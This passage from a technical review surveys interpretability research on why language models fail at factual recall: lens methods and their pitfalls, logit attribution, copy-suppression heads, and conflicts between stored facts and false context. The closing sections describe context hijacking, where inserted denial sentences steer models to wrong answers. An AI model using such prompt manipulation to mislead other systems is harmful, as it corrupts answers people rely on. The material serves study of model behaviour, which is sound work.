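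*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such layer patterns hold across models. It examined DoLa, a method that is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last. DoLa thus relies on late layers adding correct facts, which is almost the opposite of a late override. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. In the eight other models tested, accuracy stayed the same or fell, for instance from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

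Da Silva and colleagues found no layer pattern common to all ten models. In the curves they examined most closely, correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero and then began to rise at the same layer, so the correct answer was not ahead at any earlier layer. Averages can hide a minority of questions on which the correct answer leads first, so this does not rule out the fading answers that Jiang and colleagues saw. Because the ten models shared no common pattern, a critical layer found in GPT-J or a last-layer fall found in GPT-2 needs to be checked again in each new model.

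### How the lens can mislead

The logit lens is approximate partly because earlier layers may represent information differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's state through a linear map trained to approximate the model's final output.

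The choice of lens can affect when an error seems to arise. In Jiang and colleagues' failed runs, the wrong answer became visible only in the last two layers with the logit lens, which might suggest that the error arises late. With the tuned lens, it was often visible well before layer 20, and in the Barrow example from the first layer on, which might suggest that the model has been guessing all along. But because the tuned lens learns to predict the final output, it may pick up that a certain kind of question tends to end in a certain answer, before the model has computed that answer. Lioubashevski and colleagues add that the tuned lens could obscure changes among the lower-ranked tokens, which matter for a runner-up.

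Ruscio and Thompson compared the logit lens with a tuned reader of this type on the same failures. A failure counted as readable only if the correct token scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, so a general preference for city names, for example, would not be enough. The two methods often found similar numbers of readable failures but agreed less on which ones were readable. Of the failures that at least one method flagged, both flagged only 36 to 59%, depending on the model.

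Decoding a single component's output is even less reliable. In GPT-2 small, the capital overtakes the country during the MLP step of layer 10, so this MLP must contribute to the change. Yet when Lv and colleagues decoded its output alone, both names had a probability of about zero. This can happen because the lens treats the component's output as the whole state. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to the capital's logit, subtracts 1 from the country's, and adds 8 to that of an irrelevant token that started 20 behind. Decoded alone, the output appears to promote mainly the irrelevant token. In the full sum, that token is still far behind, and the capital has gained 2 on the country. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by comparing the component's contributions to the logits of the two names.

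The last layer has a trap of its own. Common software libraries return the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied. A researcher who runs the same lens code on every layer then normalises this state twice. In many current models the normalisation divides the state $x$ by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. Doing this twice gives

$$\frac{\gamma^2 \odot x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)\,\mathrm{rms}(y)}, \qquad y = \frac{\gamma \odot x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

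where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If all the gains were equal, the second pass would change nothing. With unequal gains, it counts the coordinates with large gains too heavily and can reorder the candidates. Take a two-dimensional state (1, 1) with gains 1 and 2, and two tokens with unembedding vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1). Normalising once gives logits of 3 and 2. Normalising twice gives about 1.9 and 2.5, and the other token wins.

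Two papers from 2026 made this mistake in their first versions. When Ruscio and Thompson checked theirs, the doubly normalised state matched the model's top token on only 16 to 88% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100% after the correction. They withdrew their division of models into those that fail because the correct answer lacks support and those that fail because the rival is too strong. Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the worst distortion, had seemed almost unaffected by added support for the correct answer. In the corrected experiments, which also used different prompts, added support put the right token first in 90.7% of its failures.

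Rana found the same error, among several others, and reran all the experiments. In the corrected curves for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a forbidden word emerges only in the last six of 28 layers. When the model obeys the ban, the word's probability peaks around layer 25, counting from 0, and then falls. A distorted last layer would affect this part of the curve. The fall that Lv and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small can't be purely an artefact of this kind, because it begins after the last layer's attention step, before the state that the libraries normalise.

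The error is easy to catch because the lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's output. Rana now checks this for every prompt. Datta and colleagues' claim of suppression in letter counting also concerns the last layers. They guard against the error by normalising only states that have not already passed through a normalisation layer.

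## Components that raise and lower answers

The layer curves show at which layers a candidate answer rises or falls, but not which component is responsible. Researchers split the final logits into each component's contribution to find out whether a component lowered "California" or only raised "San". They then check the result by examining the component's weights or removing the component.

### Recall as a sum

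Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, applied direct logit attribution to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They also split each head's contribution further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution to the logit of token $v$ is

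$$c_v = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \langle W_{OV}\,x_k,\; W_U[v]\rangle$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $x_k$ is the normalised vector at that token. $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. (The formula holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed.) The terms of this sum show how much of a head's effect comes from the subject, "The Colosseum", and how much from the relation, "is in the country of".

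Subject heads get over ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation, and they raise facts about the subject almost regardless of the question. A subject head still raises "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise many answers of the requested type, such as many different sports, whoever the player is. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and favour the correct answer. The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads, raising many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

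Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares cover only components that raised the logit and leave out several that lowered it.

Chughtai and colleagues also cut each group's direct path to the output. For questions about countries, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) was 0.51 before the cuts. It rose by about 250% when they cut the path from the subject heads, 710% for the relation heads, 375% for the mixed heads and 207% for the MLPs. A fall in probability from 60% to 1.6% would raise the loss by 710%.

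Relation heads have the largest effect on the loss here, even though they raise "Albania" about as much as "Italy", because the loss compares the answer with the whole vocabulary. If relation heads add 3 to the logit of every country, "Italy" rises by 3 relative to "Rome" and "the", but not relative to "Albania". A large effect on the loss therefore doesn't show that a component helped to choose the right country.

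The following sum uses invented numbers for the prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Source of the contribution | California | San | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 5.5 |

The subject heads alone would choose "San" and the MLPs alone would choose "Texas", but "California" wins the total because every group raises it.

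The same arithmetic can produce an error. Relation heads raise some answers more than others, and Chughtai and colleagues found that this pattern hardly changes with the subject. Suppose the question is about a little-known bridge in Nevada. The relation heads and MLPs together still add 4.5 to "California" and, say, 2.5 to "Nevada", so "Nevada" is 2 behind before the model uses anything it stored about the bridge. If the subject and mixed heads favour "Nevada" by only 1.5, the model answers "California", although no component lowered "Nevada".

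Relation heads thus act as a built-in preference for one type of question. In Ruscio and Thompson's split of the selection margin, this preference could fall under either term, depending on the reference prompts. If they all ask for states, the relation heads' output is part of the baseline. If they are ordinary text, most of that output counts as prompt-specific, even though it does not depend on the particular bridge.

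The additive account also explains some unexpected second-place answers. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. For the Colosseum, the order was "Italy", "Albania", "Rome". "Albania" has no special link with the Colosseum, so it presumably came second because it is a country. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a link between the subject and that answer.

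How far this extends to real errors is uncertain, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts on which the correct answer ranked in the top ten, and it usually ranked first. The built-in preference may also be weaker in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation, whose tokens already carried information about the player. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked that information from reaching the relation tokens, the head raised the same sports for every player.

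They also point out that this route runs only from a subject to its attributes. A model that can get from Oasis to the Boardwalk club may have no route from the club to the band. The model would then fail the Boardwalk question because it lacks support for "Oasis", not because something suppresses that answer. They call their evidence for this indirect.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood component that lowers answers is a copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10, which McDougall and colleagues call L10H7. It makes the model less likely to predict a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head uses the prediction already in the residual stream to select which earlier word to attend to, then writes a vector that points away from that word's unembedding vector.

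McDougall and colleagues examined the head's weights, because examples alone can't show that it does this for most words. They calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. They then calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given word. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was that same word.

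To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped the head down to copy suppression. The reduced head could use only the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, it could only lower that token's own score. They replaced the rest of its output with averages and compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

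$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced head}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head replaced by its average}}} = 76.9\%$$

Keeping only copy suppression left about 23% of the discrepancy caused by removing the head's direct effect, a 76.9% reduction. This reduction is an average over ordinary web text. It doesn't mean that the head causes 76.9% of the model's suppression or acts on 76.9% of prompts.

In factual recall, the answer is by definition not in the prompt. The prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" contains no "California" for the head to attend to, however strongly earlier layers predict it, so copy suppression can't by itself explain why a model gets this question wrong. The head can lower "Golden" or "Bridge", which would help the correct answer.

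However, experiments can easily break this condition. Solved examples before the question may contain the answer, a multiple-choice question lists it, and an instruction can name the word it forbids, as in Wang and colleagues' work on Llama-2. The head may also lower words that are absent from the prompt. For about 15% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would lower at least ten other tokens more than the token itself. If one of these were the correct answer, the head could lower it even though the prompt never mentions it. The 76.9% figure excludes such effects because the reduced head keeps only the part of its output directed at the attended token.

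It is also unclear how common such heads are. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but they explained the mechanism in detail only for GPT-2 small. Removing L10H7's direct effect in that model changed it from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This result fits Lv and colleagues' proposal about the last layer, but heads like L10H7 could also develop simply to counteract crude copying by earlier layers.

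### Copying before suppression develops

If suppressing a wrong word is useful, a model that copies but doesn't yet suppress should make characteristic mistakes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through this stage early in training. The test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification.

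After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The model's overall loss kept falling throughout this period, so it did not reveal the problem.

Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to promote the repeated name. They replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with averages from prompts with no repeated name. In four models, this raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.18 to 0.80. To check that the heads were copying, the researchers changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention of "John". The heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

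In the fully trained model, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. Early in training, that head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the head's final parameters into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement in logit difference from training, depending on model size.

The error thus has two causes: the repeated name is primed, and the component that would suppress it is missing. Correcting either one helps. This is good evidence that weak suppression of a wrong answer can contribute to a model preferring it over the correct one. But the early model only scored the repeated name higher than the correct one. On average it gave them probabilities of 2.4% and 1.2%, so it would usually have continued with some other word. The task also required no stored fact, because both names were in the prompt.

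GPT-2 small also suppresses the correct answer, "Mary", in this task. Earlier heads copy "Mary" towards the output, and head L10H7 then lowers the logit for "Mary" because the name is in the prompt. The reduction is too small to change the model's answer. Finding a component that suppresses the correct answer in a failed run therefore doesn't show that it caused the error.

### Lists and answers already given

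Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct avoid repeating answers when listing cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step, the models promote all the answers and then suppress the ones already given, rather than promoting a different answer each time.

From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised all three answers that the model would eventually give, including those already listed. Starting at around layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of the answers already listed. After answering "Beijing", for example, the model raised "Beijing" again along with "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou", then lowered "Beijing" in the last layers. These MLPs used information about the subject to promote particular answers, whereas the MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues studied raised the whole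 category whatever the subject.

Yan and Jia used two methods to trace these effects to words in the prompt. The first, Token Lens, adds up what all the heads in a layer read from a chosen set of tokens $t$ and decodes the result. In the notation used above,

$$T_v(t) = \sum_h \sum_{k\in t} \alpha_k^h\, \langle W_{OV}^h\,x_k,\; W_U[v]\rangle$$

A negative value means that attention to those tokens lowers the logit of $v$. In the last layers, attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's logit.

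Token Lens can't be used on MLPs, because they don't attend to other tokens. For them, Yan and Jia used attention knockout. They set the attention from the last position to the chosen tokens to zero in every head and layer, ran the model again and compared the MLP outputs with and without this change, $m$ and $m'$. Leaving out the normalisation, the difference for token $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \langle m - m',\; W_U[v]\rangle$$

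When late MLPs had access to the earlier answers, they lowered the logits of those answers and raised the logits of the answers still to come. A mention of "Beijing" therefore lowers the logit of "Beijing" and raises that of "Shanghai". This complicates the test of deleting a mention from the prompt, because the deletion can remove both suppression of one candidate and support for another.

The earlier answers mattered about as much as the subject. Yan and Jia added noise to either the earlier answers or the subject, then restored the states of selected components. In both cases, the best restoration recovered about 55 percentage points of the next answer's probability.

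This mechanism could cause recall failures when the same answer is needed twice. If someone asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and then asks the same about Alcatraz, both answers are "California", and a model that suppresses used answers too readily might avoid it the second time. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, so their data can't show whether this happens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got all three right for 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because the marking was strict.

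Yan and Jia also asked whether some heads specialise in suppression. They counted a head as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in its layer, and as suppressing the token if the logit was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted the subject or an answer also tended to suppress these tokens often. They conclude that recall and suppression may not be independent. The pattern could also arise because heads with large outputs cross both thresholds more often. Either way, it would be risky to label a head a "suppressor" after seeing it lower one answer.

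### When the suppressed competitor is a refusal

A chat model can also decline to answer, and this option competes with every factual answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default because an internal circuit promotes a statement that it has too little information. Recognising a well-known name inhibits this circuit. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

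Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state down into a few directions from a large learned set. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. At the last token of a name, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same directions distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

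Adding the "unknown" direction made the two-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Preventing every component from writing in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" direction at a well-known name made later heads attend less to that name, especially the heads that extract facts about it. The direction can therefore reduce support for the correct answer as well as promote a refusal. Direct logit attribution would show the reduced support as weak contributions from the extracting heads, with no component at the end lowering the answer. The recall failure would look like too little support, even though an earlier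 signal caused it.

These experiments needed strong interventions, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments show that the directions can control refusal, but are less informative about how much the directions control it in ordinary use.

Anthropic reports that the refusal is also wrongly inhibited without intervention, when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The model then makes up a plausible answer. This is an encoding failure, since the fact is missing, and the inhibition explains only why the model guessed instead of declining. The opposite error would be a recall failure, in which the model has stored the fact but the refusal stays active. Jiang and colleagues' example, in which Llama-2 replied that Isaac Barrow's field was not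 clear, might be a case of this, but they did not test for such a circuit.

### What attribution and ablation can miss

Direct logit attribution credits each component with its output as if that output stayed in the residual stream until the end. Later components can cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this erasure and give an example from GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remained in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

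$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the state contains the whole output and 0 if it contains none. For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads together removed 90.7% of the output in the median case. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the values that these heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that most of the removal was a response to that output.

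Erasure can look like suppression. The model continues the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution gives the early head a large role in favouring "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it wasn't using the prompt to work out the answer. The later heads mostly cancel this output, and to a researcher who looked only at them, they could seem to be suppressing the correct answer.

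Over a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect on the difference between the top two predictions. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so their evidence doesn't show how often erasure misleads researchers studying larger models.

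Ablation has a different weakness, self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer often compensated. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token, much like the last-layer drop in GPT-2.

Copy suppression is one source of such compensation. If copying heads add 3 to the correct name's logit and a later head subtracts 1 in response, removing the copying heads also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 2, which understates the copying heads' direct contribution.

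McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They removed three heads that copy the correct name and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the margin between the names changed. With $x_c$ for head $c$'s contribution before the removal and $y_c$ for its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

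Two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the name and copy it themselves once the original copying heads are removed. The share was measured on this narrow task and may be quite different for factual recall.

Self-repair also affects the most direct test of suppression, which is to remove the suspected suppressor. If a researcher removes L10H7, the word it would have lowered reaches L11H10 with a higher score, and L11H10 suppresses it more strongly. The word's final score may barely change, even though L10H7 was suppressing it. Cutting only the head's direct path to the output, as Chughtai and colleagues did with their groups of components, avoids this problem because later heads still receive their original input.

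## Contexts that name a wrong answer

Researchers can put a wrong answer in the prompt so that they know in advance which two answers are competing. If a model has stored that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the prompt gives London as the capital, they can trace both answers through the network. With an ordinary factual error, they first have to work out which wrong answer displaced the correct one. But answering "London" is not clearly an error here, because a prompt can also supply new information that the model ought to use. These experiments therefore show how two answers compete, which is a broader question than why recall fails.

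### "The capital of Poland is London"

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on prompts that make a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave about 63,000 prompts. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it.

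The models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, presumably because they had stored more about it. They gave the false capital less often when that city was common, so "Palikir" replaced the true answer more often than "Beijing" did. A simple baseline preference for common names would produce the opposite pattern. Perhaps the models link Beijing so firmly to China that a sentence placing it in Poland has less effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

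*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models, including Google's Gemini. When memory and context conflicted, each one-unit increase in a fact's log-popularity lowered the odds that a model followed the context by 31 to 40%.

*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment with capitals on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of them. Pythia-12B gave the true capital on 10.9% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and on 74.5% of prompts about the most common tenth. In Qwen3-32B the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%. One possible reason for the small difference is that Qwen3 models train on far more text and store even rare countries well. Some models, such as Qwen3-14B, almost never gave the true capital with this prompt, so frequency could hardly affect the result.

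Larger models generally gave the true answer more often despite a false statement in the context (rank correlation 0.53). Part of this is an encoding effect. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote any of the test books even without a false statement, so there was no stored answer for the context to override. Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them when the prompt contained no false statement.

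Further training after pre-training had no consistent effect. Averaged over six types of fact, it lowered the rate of true answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Ministral-3.

Wording mattered more than any of these factors. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital to the false one on 0% of prompts in the question format, but on 95% when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The model had clearly stored the capitals, so its failure in the question format came from competition with the false statement. Unrelated text could also change the results. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%. Putting the same text before the false statement raised it only to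 41%. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, text between the statement and the question instead weakened the effect of the false statement. Testing one prompt format is therefore not enough to call a model "context-driven" or "memory-driven".

### Reversing one head

To find out which components decide the competition, Yu and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b. Head 7 in layer 15 pushed strongly towards the true capital. They then multiplied the head's value vectors, which carry the content it takes from other tokens, by a factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha=-0.7$, the share of false capitals rose from 26% to 86.2% over the full set of prompts, and the share of true capitals fell from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the false capitals.)

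A negative factor reverses the head's effect. Suppose the head adds $c$ to the margin of "Warsaw" over "London". Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would remove $c$, whereas setting it to −0.7 lowers the margin by $1.7c$, because the head now subtracts $0.7c$ instead of adding $c$. The experiment therefore creates a suppressor of the correct answer, but it isn't evidence that one operates when the model says "London" without intervention.

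Strengthening the head is more relevant to those cases, and it raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to about 50%. If the model usually said "London" because this head was too weak, one would expect a larger improvement. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also store facts.

The words the head promotes most are largely geographical, which suggests that it supplies places rather than representing truth in general. With the same scaling on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer true answers and fewer of the answers named in the context. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that heads promoting memory and heads promoting context can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

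### Heads that penalise the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked separately at the logits of the two answers. They used CounterFact to write 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer, "Google", on 96% of them. (The word "Redefine" arguably asks for this.)

The first analysis applied the logit lens to every layer and position. In the early layers, "Apple" was easiest to decode at the subject ("iPhone"), and "Google" was easiest to decode where the prompt mentions it. At the last position, both logits rose through the network to around 15, with "Google" higher after layer 5. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs.

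Next, they decoded the output of individual heads. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 copied "Google" to the output. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 70% of all the head contributions in favour of "Apple". Both attended mainly to the word "Google", and they favoured "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head did. The two heads' contributions to the logit of "Apple" were below the average for their layers. McDougall and colleagues had previously linked both heads to copy suppression.

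To test the heads' role, Ortu and colleagues changed how strongly they attended to the false answer. For a head with attention weight $A_{ij}$ from the last position $i$ to the false answer at position $j$, they set

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha A_{ij}$$

and left the other weights unchanged. With $\alpha=5$ in both heads, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 50% of prompts, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%. Disabling the two GPT-2 heads lowered the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

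These heads can produce the increase to 50% when a researcher greatly amplifies them, but in an ordinary run they aren't strong enough to change most answers. The fall to 0.65% is better evidence about ordinary runs, where the heads seem to be necessary for most of the few true answers.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that the true answer wins mainly because the model lowers the false answer's score, which would mean that the heads suppress the false answer. The model usually outputs "Google" because copying raises that answer's score by more than these heads lower it. In the earlier table's terms, the errors come from priming that suppression is too weak to offset.

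### Does the true answer gain only on its rival?

The −1.13 figure doesn't establish suppression by itself, because only differences between logits affect the output. One test is whether the logit for "Apple" also rises relative to those of other candidates, such as "Microsoft". It should if the heads promote "Apple". If they only suppress "Google", whichever candidate ranked second should then rank first.

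Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) collected the data for this test, though for a different purpose, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They repeated the edit on GPT-2 small with two kinds of prompt. One repeats the sentence, as in the original study, and the other follows the false statement with a question: "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They kept only prompts on which the unedited model gave either the true or the false answer, so the count of other answers starts at zero.

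| Prompt format | Attention to the false answer | True answer | False answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, the false answer ranked first on 2,617 fewer prompts and the true answer on 2,418 more. With the question, the false answer ranked first on 1,996 fewer prompts, but the true answer on only 593 more and other answers on 1,403 more. Promoting the true answer would not explain why other answers made most of the gains with the question. Suppressing the false answer explains both results, provided that the true answer was usually the runner-up after a repeated sentence and often was not after a question. Dotsinski and colleagues also interpret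 the gains by other answers as evidence of suppression.

This is probably the best evidence that a component lowers one particular answer, especially together with McDougall and colleagues' analysis of L10H7's weights. However, multiplying attention by five might instead disrupt the model enough to produce odd answers. Ruling this out would require showing that the new answers already ranked second before the edit.

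Dotsinski and colleagues report that the edited model gave the true answer 94% of the time, but this percentage counts only the questions on which the model gave either the true answer or the wrong one named in the context. The model gave the true answer on about 64% of all 4,329 questions.

### The reproduction and its limits

Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but found problems with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the models completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In nearly half the cases, there was therefore no proof that a stored fact was competing with the false statement. The reproduction used a filtered set.

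More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, and most of these were about which company makes a product. Product names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer, so a model can copy it from the prompt without recalling anything. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, the edit made true answers outnumber false ones only for these two topics and for internet and telecoms.

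Replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised the rate of true answers from 5% to almost 50% without any edit, as the table shows. Much of the false answer's advantage therefore came from the model completing the same sentence in the same way. Changing the opening from "Redefine" to "Fact Check" mattered less, and GPT-2 small gave the true answer on only 3.4% of those prompts.

The two answers also competed in Llama 3.1 8B, but how they did so was much less clear. Their logits hardly moved in the first 15 layers, and the last layer added about half of each final logit. Because both answers gained from this jump, it doesn't explain which one wins. One head, L27H20, clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer only raised the rate of true answers from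 15% to 22%. Either the larger model spreads this work over more components, or the logit lens fails to find the specialised ones.

Similarity between the true and false answers also seems to matter. Ortu and colleagues found that the true answer was more common when the two words were similar. For the most similar words, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer on almost 45% of prompts. This may be because similar words have overlapping unembedding vectors, so copying "Google" also adds support for "Apple".

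### True statements about something else

A wrong answer can also appear in a true sentence about another subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The context doesn't conflict with the correct answer here, so "Tokyo" is simply wrong. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found that such sentences reduced the margin between the correct answer and the named wrong one by an average of 3.86 logits in Llama 3.1 8B. They included only prompts where the model initially favoured the correct answer and the added sentence reduced the margin by at least 0.5 logits. These were about three quarters of the total, so the average over all prompts would be lower.

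A smaller margin could mean that the logit for "Tokyo" rose or that the logit for "Beijing" fell. Niu and colleagues report both logits for the same model on questions about capitals. Adding a sentence about another country raised the wrong capital's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and the correct capital's from 19.51 to 20.68, so the margin shrank by about 3 even though both logits rose. Raw logits from different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but the correct capital also stayed in first place, while the wrong one climbed from an average rank of about 1,757 to 38. This looks like priming, with no sign that anything suppressed the correct answer.

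Switching off 36 heads selected for this effect raised the margin with the extra sentence from 7.69 to 13.20, above the 10.76 measured without the sentence. Zheng and Shi saw the same overshoot when they switched off 80 heads identified on a mixture of relations, which restored 146% of the lost margin on average. Such heads clearly affect the margin, but because of the overshoot, the size of the recovery doesn't measure how much of the original error they caused.

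In these examples the correct capital stayed well ahead. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives clearer evidence on whether priming leads to errors, because the models it tested wrote out their answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of questions correctly with no added context. Its accuracy fell to 44.7% after a true sentence about another subject and to 22.4% after a false sentence about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% with no added context to 73.0% after the true sentence and 55.3% after the false one.

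*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that model size has opposite effects on two kinds of priming. Between the 410-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the measured effect of false context fell from 4.85 to 2.06, while the effect of a random word rose from 1.68 to 2.78. Larger models may therefore be better at discounting a false claim but no less prone to simple copying.

### Context hijacking

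A sentence that denies a wrong answer can lead a model to give that answer. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but when "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes before the same prompt, it answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024). Gemma-2B made the same error, as did LLaMA-7B in an example that repeats the denial eight times.

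They tested the effect on all 21,919 items of CounterFact, each with a prompt, a true answer and a false one. For the Eiffel Tower the false answer is Guam, so the altered prompt reads "Do not think of Guam. The Eiffel Tower is in". Their efficacy score is the share of items for which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The score rose when they added one such sentence and kept rising as they added more copies, up to five. True denials, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam", had a similar effect for the four types of fact they tried.

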